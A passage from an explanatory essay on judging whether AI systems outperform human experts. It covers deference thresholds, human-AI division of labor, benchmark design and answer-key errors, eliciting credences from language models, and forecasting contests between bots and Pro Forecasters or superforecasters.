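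When a precaution is worthwhile even at a low probability, it may be right to act on the less reliable source. If the radiologist diagnoses cancer and the 90% system classifies the case as benign, the chance of cancer is 31%, well above the 5% that would justify a follow-up scan. Disagreement also makes further tests more valuable. The two are wrong only 2.7% of the time when they agree, but the better source is wrong 31% of the time when they disagree, so a test that settles the diagnosis prevents about eleven times as many mistakes per patient in cases of disagreement.

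No single accuracy gap therefore justifies deference for every kind of decision. A hospital could still set a threshold for each kind, preferably stated as the probability the decision requires. The hit rates and the overlap of mistakes then determine whether the system's answer is enough to meet that threshold.

### Whether people still add information

An expert who is worse than a system overall may still be better on some questions, and the system's credences may indicate which ones. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) tested this with members of the public. In the first stage, 1,501 participants each judged 30 statements drawn from Wikipedia as true or false, and were paid more for better judgments. They could search the web, and they saw a calibrated credence from GPT-4o, a language model without internet access. The researchers then estimated the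 participants' hit rate at each level of the credence they were shown. They call this curve a sufficient statistic because, if people respond only to the probability they see, a designer needs to know nothing else about them to find the best way to divide the work.

When the model's credence was 0.5, the participants had a hit rate of 62%, compared with the 50% they would have had by following the model. When its credence was below 0.33 or above 0.69, they would have done better by following it. The best policy is therefore to follow the model when it is confident and leave the uncertain statements to people.

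A second experiment tested five policies on new participants, and the results mostly matched the predictions.

| Who decides | Hit rate |
|---|---|
| People without the model's credence | 68.9% |
| People who see the model's credence | 72.3% |
| The model alone | 73.3% |
| The model when confident, otherwise people who don't see its credence | 74.7% |
| The model when confident, otherwise people who see its credence | 74.9% |

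The model was about four points more accurate than unaided people, and people who saw its credence before deciding were slightly less accurate than the model alone. Dividing the work between people and the model was more accurate than leaving everything to the model, so people still had information that it lacked. Showing people the model's credence on the statements left to them improved accuracy by almost nothing. A statistical rule that optimally combined the participants' judgments with the model's credence reached 75.3%, so the simple division of labor captured nearly all the information people could add.

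The participants used the model poorly mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgment. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. Correcting this overconfidence would have raised their hit rate by 1.7 points, while correcting their neglect of the model would have raised it by 0.1. According to Agarwal and colleagues, an earlier study of professional radiologists found the reverse. The radiologists gave their own reading 0.87 of its proper weight but gave the AI system's 0.26, which is like treating a system that is right 90% of the time as if it were right 64% of the time.

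People's contribution shrinks as the models improve. Agarwal and colleagues estimated what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, if it could search the web. Its hit rate on a sample of 5,000 statements was 86.4%, against 73.3% for GPT-4o. The best policy would still leave 13.9% of the statements to people, down from 45.5%, but the policy's advantage over letting the model decide everything would fall from 2.3 percentage points to 0.4. If people made every decision after seeing the model's credence, their hit rate would be only 83.0%. These estimates assume that people would respond to the new model's credences as they did to the old one's. The model's true hit rate may be higher, because the official answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12 of the 20 apparent errors that the researchers checked.

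The participants were laypeople judging facts that a search engine could often settle, and specialists may well have more to add. A radiologist who has examined the patient has information that the system would not gain by reading scans better. A hospital could measure how much this helps in the same way, by recording how often radiologists are right at each level of the system's credence and letting them decide the scans at levels where they are more accurate than the system.

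## Setting up a fair comparison of an AI system with experts

The two hit rates used in every calculation so far come from a test, and whoever designs it decides which experts take part, which questions they answer and which answers count as correct. Any of these decisions can change the gap between the two rates by several percentage points, and some can turn a lead for the system into a lead for the experts.

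### Which experts

Suppose five radiologists read the same archive of scans and are right on 75%, 80%, 82%, 86% and 92% of them, while an AI system is right on 85%. The system is more accurate than the median radiologist (82%) and the average (83%), but less accurate than two of the five. Which comparison matters depends on who would read the scans if the system didn't. A hospital where any of the five might read a scan should compare the system with the average, since that is the accuracy it would be replacing. A patient who can choose the best of the five should compare it with 92%. If three radiologists decide difficult cases together, the right comparison is with their joint verdict.

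Comparing a system with the best-scoring expert can make the system look worse than it is, because the top score may be partly luck. Suppose ten equally good radiologists, each with a true hit rate of 80%, read 100 scans. The luckiest of them will be right on about 86. A system with a true hit rate of 85% would seem worse than the best expert, although it is better than all ten. Researchers can avoid this mistake by using one set of scans to find the best expert and another to compare that expert with the system.

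The same problem affects small groups. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a test of how well an AI system builds software agents, two people attempted each task, and the system trailed the stronger of the two on most tasks. This would happen even if the system and both people were equally good, because each would come top on about a third of the tasks, leaving the system behind the stronger person on about two thirds. The result therefore doesn't show that people are better. The system scored no higher than either person on three tasks, but luck alone would also produce this about a third of the time. *AppSci-Bench* concludes that neither side is consistently ahead.

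Many human baselines don't involve experts. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. That suits its aim of locating AI systems within the range of human abilities. But a system could beat nearly all adults at reading chest scans and still be worse than every radiologist.

Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, trace contradictory headlines about AI and human ability partly to such differences between samples. They propose measuring the difficulty of a question by the share p of the world's population who could answer it:

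difficulty = −log_B(p)

With a base of 10, a question that one person in 100 can answer has difficulty 2, and one that one person in 1,000 can answer has difficulty 3. Nobody has tested a sample of the whole world, so Romero and colleagues ask a language model to extrapolate from the groups that have taken a test. They checked this method by predicting a full sample's results from those of a subgroup, and the best version had low errors. The scale gives "above human level" a clear meaning, but it doesn't replace a baseline of experts, because a question that one person in 1,000 can answer may be easy for every radiologist or hard for most of them.

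### Tools, time and settings

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* also recommends giving people and AI systems the same instructions, examples, response format and tools. Matching the conditions helps researchers find out why one side does better, but it can also handicap one side. For example, if a system reads only the current scan, matched conditions would stop a radiologist from looking at the patient's earlier scans, which she would have in any real case. Epistemic superiority depends partly on the evidence each side has, so a test of it should give each side what it would have in practice. Ideally, researchers would test the radiologist both with and without the earlier scans. If she does better than the system only when she has them, the system might overtake her once it can use them too.

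Experts' usual tools now include AI. Participants in *AppSci-Bench* had a soft limit of four hours per task and could use Claude Code, a programming assistant, with the model Claude Opus 4.8. If software developers normally work this way, their results are a fair baseline for what a company would get by hiring one, but they can't show how the system compares with a developer working without AI. In *AI and Its Shifting Roles in the Therapeutic Relationship*, Igoumenidis and Velonaki (2026) similarly think that the fair comparison in medicine is between a clinician with an established, validated tool and a clinician with a newer model whose behavior in unfamiliar cases is uncertain.

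Time limits matter most for hard questions. A typical problem in FrontierMath, a mathematics test maintained by the research institute Epoch AI, takes a researcher in the relevant field several hours, and the hardest take days. An expert with one hour would run out of time on most of them. When Epoch AI runs the test itself, it lets each model use up to a million tokens (words or parts of words) and run computer code (*FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, 2026).

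The test setup can also put the AI system at a disadvantage. The developer of Claude 3.5 Sonnet reported that it answered 65% of the questions correctly on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 science questions. Epoch AI measured 55%, with an uncertainty of three points, and attributes the difference to evaluation settings. Another model, Yi-34B-Chat, scored only 15% on the same questions, below the 25% expected from guessing among the four options. It often failed to put its answer in the required form and got no credit. If a radiologist wrote correct diagnoses in the wrong box, a researcher would probably not count them as mistakes. Because settings can matter this much, Epoch AI also compares developers' reported scores with its own.

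Epoch runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond and averages the results. A developer could instead take the most common answer to each question across the 16 runs, which would usually raise the score. That is fair if users will also get the most common of several answers, but not if they will get the answer from a single run.

### What researchers should report

In a 2025 review of human baselines in AI evaluations, Wei and colleagues found widespread faults. According to Romero and colleagues, these included samples that were small or chosen for convenience, tests that gave people and models different questions, and human scores reported without an estimate of uncertainty. That uncertainty is often large. If three experts each answer 20 questions and get 70% right overall, the 95% interval runs from about 58% to 82%, even without allowing for differences between experts.

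*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' abilities in chemistry and biology, sets out what readers need to know about a human baseline:

- how many people took part, what qualifications they had and how the researchers recruited them
- how well they did, and why the researchers chose that summary of their scores if it differs from the one for the model
- how the people's test differed from the model's
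- under what conditions they worked, including the resources they could use

If there is no human baseline, the developer should explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible and give another point of reference. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three developers' reports from spring 2025 against the standard. All three included several of the recommended details, but many appeared inconsistently, and a few were missing from every report.

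Drogt, Milota and colleagues (2024) wrote ethical guidance on reporting and evaluating claims that AI outperforms doctors. Igoumenidis and Velonaki, who cite this guidance, ask that such claims be specific and well supported by evidence, and that developers demonstrate superior performance in real clinical practice on the mix of patients a service treats. They also warn against assuming that newer systems are as reliable as older ones. The older rule-based programs did a narrow job that researchers could check against a clear standard, while people value the newer machine-learning models for handling unusual cases, where their behavior is hardest to verify.

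The claim "AI outperforms radiologists" is too vague for readers to tell what evidence would refute it. A more specific claim would be that, on 1,000 consecutive chest scans from one hospital, the system's answers matched later biopsies or follow-up more often than those of the hospital's eight radiologists, who had the patients' records. That claim would still leave open whether the system would outperform radiologists at another hospital.

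These problems can affect products already in wide use. *Comparison of radiological interpretation made by veterinary radiologists* examines AI software that reads X-rays of cats and dogs. A commentary on the study criticizes its small sample, weak statistics and lack of an independent record of what was wrong with the animals. By March 2024, more than 2,300 clinics were using the software.

### Which questions

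A system can be superior to experts across a field but inferior in an easily recognized part of it. For example, a system might be right on 95% of routine scans and a radiologist on 88%, but on scans of patients with scarred lungs, the system might be right on 60% and the radiologist on 80%.

| Share of patients with scarred lungs | System | Radiologist |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (general hospital) | 91.5% | 87.2% |
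| 26% | 85.9% | 85.9% |
| 50% (specialist clinic) | 77.5% | 84.0% |

Only the mix of patients changes from one row to the next, so a study at a general hospital can't show which side is superior at a specialist clinic. The average is also a poor guide within the general hospital. Scarring is visible, so the hospital could send scans with scarring to the radiologist and the rest to the system, and be right on 93.5%. If nobody could recognize the difficult scans in advance, the hospital would have to choose between the two by their averages.

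The mix of easy and hard problems in a test also determines how much it can reveal. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by solving five of its six problems, but Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* argues that this result reveals little about progress. The five were no harder than problems that AI systems could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than any they had solved. Likewise, scans that everyone or no one can read correctly make a study larger without helping to distinguish a system's performance from that of experts.

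Test designers sometimes remove questions that current models can answer, to keep the test hard. The resulting scores understate those models' accuracy on the original range of questions. Similarly, removing every question that an expert missed would overstate experts' accuracy.

Leaked questions distort a test in the system's favor. According to *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025), public test sets often find their way into models' training data, whether or not the developers intend it, and the models can then memorize the answers. If a system would be right on a share h of new questions and has memorized a share m of the test, and the memorized questions are no easier or harder than the rest, its expected score is

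h + m(1 − h)

If a system could correctly answer 65% of questions it hadn't seen, but had memorized the answers to 30% of the test, it would score 75.5%. It would appear to beat experts who are right on 70% by more than five points, when it is actually five points worse. The apparent lead would disappear on new questions, which are the ones people need its help with. *Benchmarking is Broken* reports that models with supposedly superhuman scores often fail badly on questions unlike those in the test.

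Epoch AI keeps all but twelve of the FrontierMath problems private to prevent leaks. But OpenAI, which funded the test, has exclusive access to some of the private problems, so outsiders may struggle to verify that its models compete on equal terms. Questions about future events avoid this problem because their answers don't exist yet.

### Errors in the answer key

Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the FrontierMath problems, yet many contained errors. In May 2026, Epoch AI posted a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that most of the flags were probably valid. On June 12, Epoch released a second version with 135 problems corrected and 12 removed, which together made up 42% of the original 350.

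Epoch AI wrote in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that the new version of FrontierMath "shows a significant increase in AI math capabilities". The models' measured ability increased, but correcting a test doesn't make them better at mathematics. Scores rose while the ranking of the models stayed broadly similar, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which reposted Epoch's announcement.

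A faulty answer key lowers the scores of good answerers the most. If a third of the answers in the key for a mathematics test are wrong, a perfect mathematician can score only about 67%. The errors also shrink the measured gap between two sides. Let e be the share of questions for which the key is wrong and k the number of possible answers. Someone who answers correctly gets credit when the key is right, which has a chance of 1 − e. Someone who answers incorrectly gets credit only if the key is wrong and contains the same wrong answer, which has a chance of e/(k − 1) if mistakes fall at random. A true gap of d therefore appears as

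d × (1 − e − e/(k − 1))

The table gives the measured gap when the true gap is ten points.

| Share of the key that is wrong | Yes-or-no questions | Four options | Open answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.0 | 9.3 | 9.5 |
| 10% | 8.0 | 8.7 | 9.0 |
| One third | 3.3 | 5.6 | 6.7 |

Random errors in the answer key shrink the measured gap between the system and the experts, but don't reverse it unless the key is wrong more often than right. Errors that the key shares with one side can reverse it, and this risk is greatest when expert opinion is itself the key. Suppose experts wrote the key to a 100-question test and got eight answers wrong because of a common misconception. An expert who gives the same eight wrong answers and misses twelve other questions is right on 80% of the test but scores 88% against the key. A system that answers those eight correctly and misses ten others is right on 90%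 but scores 82%.

FrontierMath's errors seem to have affected the models fairly evenly, since the rankings hardly changed. This is somewhat reassuring for comparisons between models, but not for comparisons with experts, who may well share more of the answer key's mistakes than the models do.

Errors in the answer key also penalize justified confidence. If 5% of the key is wrong and a system is certain of the correct answer to every question, it gets a Brier score of 0.05 and an infinite logarithmic score. It would get better scores by reporting 0.95, even though all its answers are right. Researchers who didn't know about the errors would call the system overconfident. Researchers should therefore check the key on the questions that a system got wrong with high confidence, and on a random sample of the others.

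### GPQA Diamond

Romero and colleagues give GPQA Diamond as an example of a test on which many models surpass human experts. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), the full GPQA ("Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A") has 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Specialists wrote them to be hard to answer with a search engine. The experts who tried them either had a PhD in the relevant field or were still working toward one. Skilled people from other fields also tried them, spending more than 30 minutes per question on average with free use of the web.

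| Who answered | Questions | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Experts in the field | Full GPQA | 65% |
| Experts, discounting problems they identified in retrospect | Full GPQA | 74% |
| Skilled non-experts with web access | Full GPQA | 34% |
| Experts in the field | Diamond | About 70% |
| GPT-4, when the test came out | Diamond | 39% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Diamond | 95.45% |

The figure of about 70% comes from Romero and colleagues, and Gemini's score comes from Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*, a table updated on September 1, 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6 were close behind, with 95.20% and 94.70%. Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models because scores are now too high to distinguish between them.

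Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* gives 65% as the experts' score on the Diamond questions, but that was their score on the full set. The difference matters because the test's creators selected 198 questions for Diamond that both expert checkers had answered correctly and most non-experts had answered incorrectly. If the creators applied this rule strictly, the two checkers scored 100% on Diamond because of how the questions were selected, so their score can't show how other experts would do.

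Such a choice can change experts' scores considerably. Suppose that experts have a 90% chance of answering each question in the easier half of a test correctly and a 40% chance for each question in the harder half, which gives them 65% overall. Two experts would both be right on 81% of the easier half and 16% of the harder half. If the designers keep only the questions both answered correctly, about five sixths of the new test comes from the easier half. A new expert would score about 82% on it, while the two experts used to select the questions would score 100%. The measured score of the same profession therefore depends on which questions and experts the researchers use. For Diamond, the only suitable baseline comes from experts who had no part in choosing the questions.

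If 70% is roughly right, the leading systems are about 25 points ahead of individual experts. Leaked questions are unlikely to explain the whole gap. A model that could answer 70% of the questions without leaks would need to have memorized about 85% of the rest to score 95%. Chance is not a plausible explanation for a gap this large on 198 questions either.

The scores support only the claim that the best current systems answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in three sciences correctly more often than individual people with advanced training in the relevant science. They don't show that the systems are better than a panel of experts or leading professors. They also don't cover open-ended questions, such as which experiment to run next. Gemini's score corresponds to 189 right answers and nine wrong ones. If all nine mistakes were among 15 questions on one topic, Gemini would have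 answered only 40% of the questions on that topic correctly, and this wouldn't be visible in the overall score.

The scores can't be used to rank the leading systems either, because each question is worth half a percentage point and a few errors in the answer key would account for the differences between their scores. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), by the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and a consortium of contributors, introduces Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test, because language models already score above 90% on popular older tests.

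### Obtaining credences from a language model

None of these scores tests the credence condition, because they record only whether each answer was right. To test it, researchers first need a credence from each side. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, describe three ways of getting one from a language model, using the statement that David Fincher directed the film *Fight Club*:

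- Stated confidence: the researcher asks the model how confident it is. If it outputs "75%", its credence is supposed to be 0.75.
- Agreement across samples: the researcher asks who directed the film 100 times. If the model names Fincher 95 times, its credence is supposed to be about 0.95. If it names him 40 times, Sofia Coppola 35 times and Quentin Tarantino 25 times, it is supposed to be about 0.4.
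- Token probability: a language model produces text by calculating a probability for every possible next token. The researcher asks whether the statement is true or false and reads off the probability of "True".

The three methods can give very different numbers for the same model and statement, and token probability alone can give several. Suppose the researcher asks, "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?" and the model gives the token "Yes" a probability of 0.55. Other affirmative tokens, such as "sure" and "absolutely", total 0.13, negative tokens total 0.20, "probably" gets 0.07, and irrelevant tokens make up the remaining 0.05.

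| Rule | Credence | Brier score if the statement is true |
|---|---|---|
| Use "Yes" alone | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| Add all affirmative tokens | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| Divide the affirmative total by the affirmative and negative totals together | 0.77 | 0.05 |

The choice of rule changes the score by a factor of four for the same model output. Keeling and Street reject all three rules. The first ignores other ways of saying yes, the second counts irrelevant tokens against the statement, and the third ignores "probably". They see no obvious way to include "probably", because the word expresses a degree of confidence and also has a probability of its own. Rewording the question as "Is it true that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?" can change the probabilities too.

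Agreement across samples depends on settings that the user chooses. One of them, temperature, controls how varied the output is. At temperature T, the probability of token i is

pᵢ = exp(xᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ/T)

where xᵢ is the score the model has calculated for that token. Suppose there are only two possible answers and the model favors one with a probability of 0.8 at a temperature of 1. The favored answer will appear in about 80% of samples. At a temperature of 0.5 it will appear in about 94%, and at a temperature of 2 in about 67%. Another common setting, top-p, restricts the choice to the likeliest tokens whose combined probability exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, the favored answer in this example would appear every time, and the model would seem certain.

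Keeling and Street suggest sampling at the temperature used in training, typically 1, without excluding any tokens. For one-token answers, the agreement rate then approaches the token probability as the number of samples grows. The two can still differ when a model writes out its reasoning before answering. That reasoning may already have determined the answer, so the probability of the answer token may be close to 1 even if other runs would have reached a different conclusion.

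Stated confidence is also partly random, because the model samples the number as it does any other text. A model that outputs "75%" once might output "90%" the next time. Repeating the question and looking at the spread of answers would help, but the sampling settings affect that spread too. Even for a single model, the size of the difference between the methods therefore changes with the settings, the wording and the type of question.

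### Whether the numbers are credences

Keeling and Street argue that researchers who attribute credences to language models usually mean it literally. These researchers want models to be honest about their own confidence, which makes sense only if models have degrees of confidence. Keeling and Street conclude that this is plausible but that the evidence is inconclusive. For example, a model that can describe a place after moving through it by text commands might have degrees of confidence about where things are, or it might rely only on statistical patterns in language. Even if models do have credences, the three methods may fail to measure them.

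*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes looking for beliefs inside the model instead. Researchers can encourage people to report their beliefs honestly by paying them according to the Brier scores of their forecasts. This method doesn't work on a language model, which can't receive the payment and may not care about money. But researchers can inspect every calculation a model makes, which they can't do with a person.

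Herrmann and Levinstein propose four requirements that an internal state should satisfy, at least to some degree, to count as belief-like:

- Accuracy: it should mostly match the truth on questions the model can be expected to get right.
- Coherence: it should be consistent, so that rewording a statement doesn't change it and denying the statement reverses it.
- Uniformity: it should work in the same way across subjects.
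- Use: the model should use it in producing its output.

Accuracy alone is not enough. An earlier paper by the same two researchers tested a probe, a small separate program that reads a model's internal state and predicts whether a statement is true. The probe's developers had trained it on statements such as "Paris is the capital of France". When the two researchers added negated statements, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", its accuracy on one set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The probe had apparently detected something other than truth that coincided with it in the original statements.

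Researchers can score the numbers a model gives without settling whether it has beliefs. It is best to test the model, its settings and the method of obtaining the numbers as one system. A model might meet the condition with one method and fail it with another, which is a reason to report the method along with the score.

A system's internal state matters more when it acts without reporting its confidence as a number. If an AI system orders tests itself, a good record of stated confidence gives little assurance unless the same confidence guides its choices. Herrmann and Levinstein's requirement of use is the relevant one in such cases.

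### Calibration and the experts' missing credences

A credence obtained in one of these ways can be checked for calibration like any other, but the result applies only to the kind of questions in the test. A model that gives every answer on GPQA Diamond a credence of 0.95 and gets 95% of them right is well calibrated on that test. If it also gave every answer a credence of 0.95 on a harder exam but got only half of them right, its Brier score there would be about 0.45, much worse than the 0.25 it would get by reporting 0.5. High accuracy on an easier test is therefore little evidence of whether a model can recognize questions it is likely to get wrong.

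Leaderboards rarely show how well calibrated a model is. Vals AI's table lists each model's accuracy, cost and response time but not its calibration. FrontierMath gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or no answer, so guessing scores at least as well as reporting doubt. Keeling and Street note that other researchers have objected to such rankings because two models with the same accuracy can differ in how uncertain they are.

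Another problem is that most comparisons with experts record only the experts' answers. Collecting their credences would take little extra effort. The researcher could ask for a probability for each option and pay the experts by the Brier score. The experts may be overconfident too, like the participants in the experiment with Wikipedia statements.

A very large gap in hit rates can settle part of the credence condition without this information. Suppose an expert is right on 70% of four-option questions. If she is well calibrated, she scores best when she knows exactly which answers she knows. She would then be certain, and right, on 60% of the questions and guess on the other 40% with a credence of 0.25, getting another 10% of the total right. Her Brier score for her chosen answers would be 0.4 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.075. A system that is right on 95.45% and always certain would score 0.045,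 which is better. On these figures, the leading systems would have more accurate credences than any well-calibrated expert by the Brier score, as long as they always reported a credence above about 0.78 in their answers.

Researchers can't draw the same conclusion from the logarithmic score. The expert in this best case would score 0.225. The system would score 0.219 if it always reported 0.99, but 0.315 if it always reported 0.999, so it could be slightly ahead or well behind. Even if the system led by 25 points in hit rate, researchers would have to record the credences to know which scored better.

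## Forecasting contests between AI systems and the best human forecasters

In forecasting contests, people and AI systems both give credences, which GPQA Diamond and similar tests don't collect. They might estimate the probability that OpenAI will file for a stock-market listing by March 15. No model can have memorized the answer, because it doesn't exist yet. Within a few months the outcome is known, and the organizers can use a proper scoring rule to compare people with AI systems on the same questions.

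Contests report scores for credences but hardly ever hit rates, so nearly all their evidence concerns the credence condition. A hit rate is a crude measure of forecasting anyway. In the spring 2026 tournament held by Metaculus, a forecasting platform, someone who always predicted "no" would have been right on 67% of the yes-or-no questions.

### How the contests work

Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026) describes a program with three parts: a leaderboard of general-purpose models that all receive the same prompt, tournaments for forecasting programs ("bots") that anyone can enter, and human baselines. The strongest baseline is a team of ten Pro Forecasters, whom Metaculus selects for their records on the platform and for explaining their forecasts clearly.

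In the spring season, which ran from January to April 2026, the Pros and the bots shared 99 scored questions on subjects from elections to gasoline prices. The Pros had three days for each question and could see and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots answered in the last hour and a half and couldn't see what the Pros had said. Metaculus formed a bot team from the ten best of 173 bots, choosing them by their results on other questions, so luck in qualifying didn't carry over into the comparison. For yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' credences. When such a question resolves to "yes",

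head-to-head score = 100 × ln(bot team's credence / Pro team's credence)

where both credences are in "yes". This is the difference between the two teams' logarithmic scores, multiplied by 100. A negative score means that the Pros did better, and the difficulty of the question cancels out because both teams answered it. If the Pros gave the actual outcome 0.80 and the bots gave it 0.79, the score is about −1.3.

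Penalties under the logarithmic score have no upper limit, so Metaculus rejects numeric forecasts that put almost no probability inside the permitted range. This makes the test slightly easier for bots because, as Metaculus acknowledges, they aren't penalized for their worst numeric forecasts. The website doesn't let people enter such forecasts either.

ForecastBench, the other main contest, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting competitions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes its two kinds of question. Market questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus. Software generates the dataset questions by filling in templates from series such as share prices, economic statistics and records of armed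 conflict. Epoch AI notes that ForecastBench continually samples new rounds of questions.

The Institute, which runs the contest, last collected forecasts from superforecasters in 2024, so today's systems have answered different questions from the people they are compared with. It therefore adjusts the scores for difficulty, which requires a link between the two sets of questions, such as an unchanged model that has answered both. If that model has a Brier score of 0.12 on the 2024 questions and 0.15 on the 2026 ones, the later questions seem harder by 0.03, and a new system that scores 0.11 on them gets an adjusted score of 0.08. This assumes that the later questions would be harder for superforecasters by the same amount. Checking that would require superforecasters to answer them.

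### Results against Pro Forecasters

The table shows the bot team's score for each season in which it was compared with the Pros. The last column converts that score into the probability the bots would have given an outcome to which the Pros gave 0.80.

| Season | Bot team's score | 95% interval | Equivalent credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 0.715 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 0.732 |
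| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 0.670 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 | 0.655 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 | 0.790 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6 | 0.798 |

The spring figures come from *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, by Metaculus's Ben Wilson (September 2, 2026), and the summer score comes from his *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 1, 2026). The summer interval is calculated from the reported p-value of 0.935. Scores varied more from question to question in the summer, so that result is less informative than the spring one, although it looks closer to a tie. Pooling the two seasons gives about −1.0, with an interval from −4.1 to 2.1. Anyone who would accept a loss of five points could call the bot team non-inferior to the Pros, but these results don't show that it is superior.

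The earlier distinction between the size of errors and the number of wins matters here. In the spring, the Pros had the better score on 64% of the questions. If the teams were equally likely to win each question, a split that uneven would occur only about once in 100 seasons. The bots' average score was nearly as good because they tended to win by larger margins. If "more likely to hold accurate credences" meant being closer to the truth more often, the Pros would be clearly superior. But on the average score, which is a better measure for most decisions, the teams are too close to tell which is superior.

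The bots did better than the Pros on numeric questions (3.5) and worse on yes-or-no questions (−2.5) and multiple-choice questions (−5.0). There were only nine multiple-choice questions, and Metaculus warns against relying on any of these figures.

Individual bots did worse than the bot team. In the spring, the best bot scored −4.5 against the Pro team, and nine of the ten Pros finished above every bot in a ranking of individuals. By the summer, only four Pros did. This ranking adds up points, so it also rewards answering more questions. Preseen-Chestnut, a bot that answered 71 questions, came 15th in the spring although its average score was higher than those of six Pros. In the summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1, so the bot team's near tie with the Pros depends on picking good bots first.

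### Results against superforecasters and crowds

On April 13, 2026, superforecasters still led AI on ForecastBench's market questions by 80.3 to 75.8, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026). These scores use the Brier Index, 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so higher is better and answering 0.5 to everything earns 50. The underlying Brier scores are about 0.039 and 0.059. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* describes a gap of this size as "almost 50% more accurate", although it is only 4.5 points on the index. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an incentive to use the larger-sounding figure.

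In early July, the superforecasters' median forecast still ranked first overall, with an index of 69.3, according to Lightning Rod's reading of the leaderboard. Later that month, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several systems had probably reached parity with the superforecasters. A system built by the company Cassi was the first named system to rank above them on market questions. The p-value for Cassi's overall comparison with the superforecasters was 0.41, and submissions from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values between 0.14 and 0.16. A value of 0.14 means that an equally accurate system would fall at least that far behind about one time in seven, which is rather weak support for calling the two equal. The Institute says that the results fit parity better than outperformance.

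Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts in this comparison date from 2024, and the Institute lists the same problem among its caveats. The objection is strong for market questions, because in April an error of 0.02 in the estimated difficulty would have been as large as the whole gap between humans and AI. The Institute planned to collect new forecasts from superforecasters in the fall of 2026, which would replace the extrapolation with a direct comparison.

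AI systems are probably ahead on dataset questions. Seventeen submissions ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard in July. All seventeen leads depend on the same estimate of what superforecasters would have scored, so many could disappear together if that estimate is too low. Submissions usually join this leaderboard about ten days after their forecasts, so the early rankings mostly concern very short-range movements in data. Computers can look up long series of figures faster than people can, so we would expect them to do well here.

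A reader of an earlier Forecasting Research Institute post complained that the contest compares one AI system with the median forecast of a crowd of superforecasters. That median is usually more accurate than a typical member's forecast, so matching it is more impressive than matching a typical superforecaster. But Cassi's system also combines several models, so the comparison is less uneven than it sounds.

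Prediction market prices are a different and demanding human benchmark. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) recalculated the market scores of 527 forecasters as of August 11. Among those with enough resolved questions, 442 did worse than they would have by copying the market price they were given. None did significantly better than the price after Dominus corrected for the number of tests, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. Correcting for so many tests requires a strict threshold, so the analysis could easily have missed a small real advantage. Still, a high score on market questions may come more from staying close to the market price than from knowing something the traders don't.

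### The 2026 Metaculus Cups

The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal contest in which people and AI systems compete as individuals on about fifty questions. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that people took the first two places in the spring 2026 Cup and an AI system from the startup Preseen came third. Metaculus users then gave a 15% chance that a bot would win the summer Cup. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that an AI system did win on September 5, the first time one had won a seasonal Cup, and that other AI systems came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants.

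Fifty questions are too few to show that the winner was the best forecaster, or even that AI systems were better than the leading people. On about 99 questions in the spring bot tournament, the Pros' individual averages had 95% intervals of roughly ±7 points, which would widen to about ±10 on fifty. The top ten in that ranking were only five points apart. Comparisons between two entrants can be more precise than this, because people who answer the same questions share some of their luck. Even so, if two sides' scores varied as much as the bot and Pro teams' scores did in the spring, a side that was truly worse by 1.25 points per question would finish ahead in about 31% of fifty-question contests. An 80% chance of detecting a gap that small would require about 1,650 questions, or more than five years of tournaments at the spring season's rate.

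The Cup also rewards forecasters for being close to the truth early, a skill that this calculation leaves out. But the standings suggest that luck plays a large part. Alexander found that only two of the people in the spring top ten were also in the top ten partway through the summer, along with two AI systems. By then, Preseen-Chestnut had fallen to 40th.

If ten AI systems and ten people were in serious contention and all twenty were equally good, an AI system would win half of the Cups, and AI systems would take at least three of the top five places half of the time. The summer result is therefore about what we would expect if the best systems were only as good as the best human entrants. It is much stronger evidence that the best systems are better than a typical entrant, since weak forecasters would rarely take so many of the top places among hundreds of entrants.

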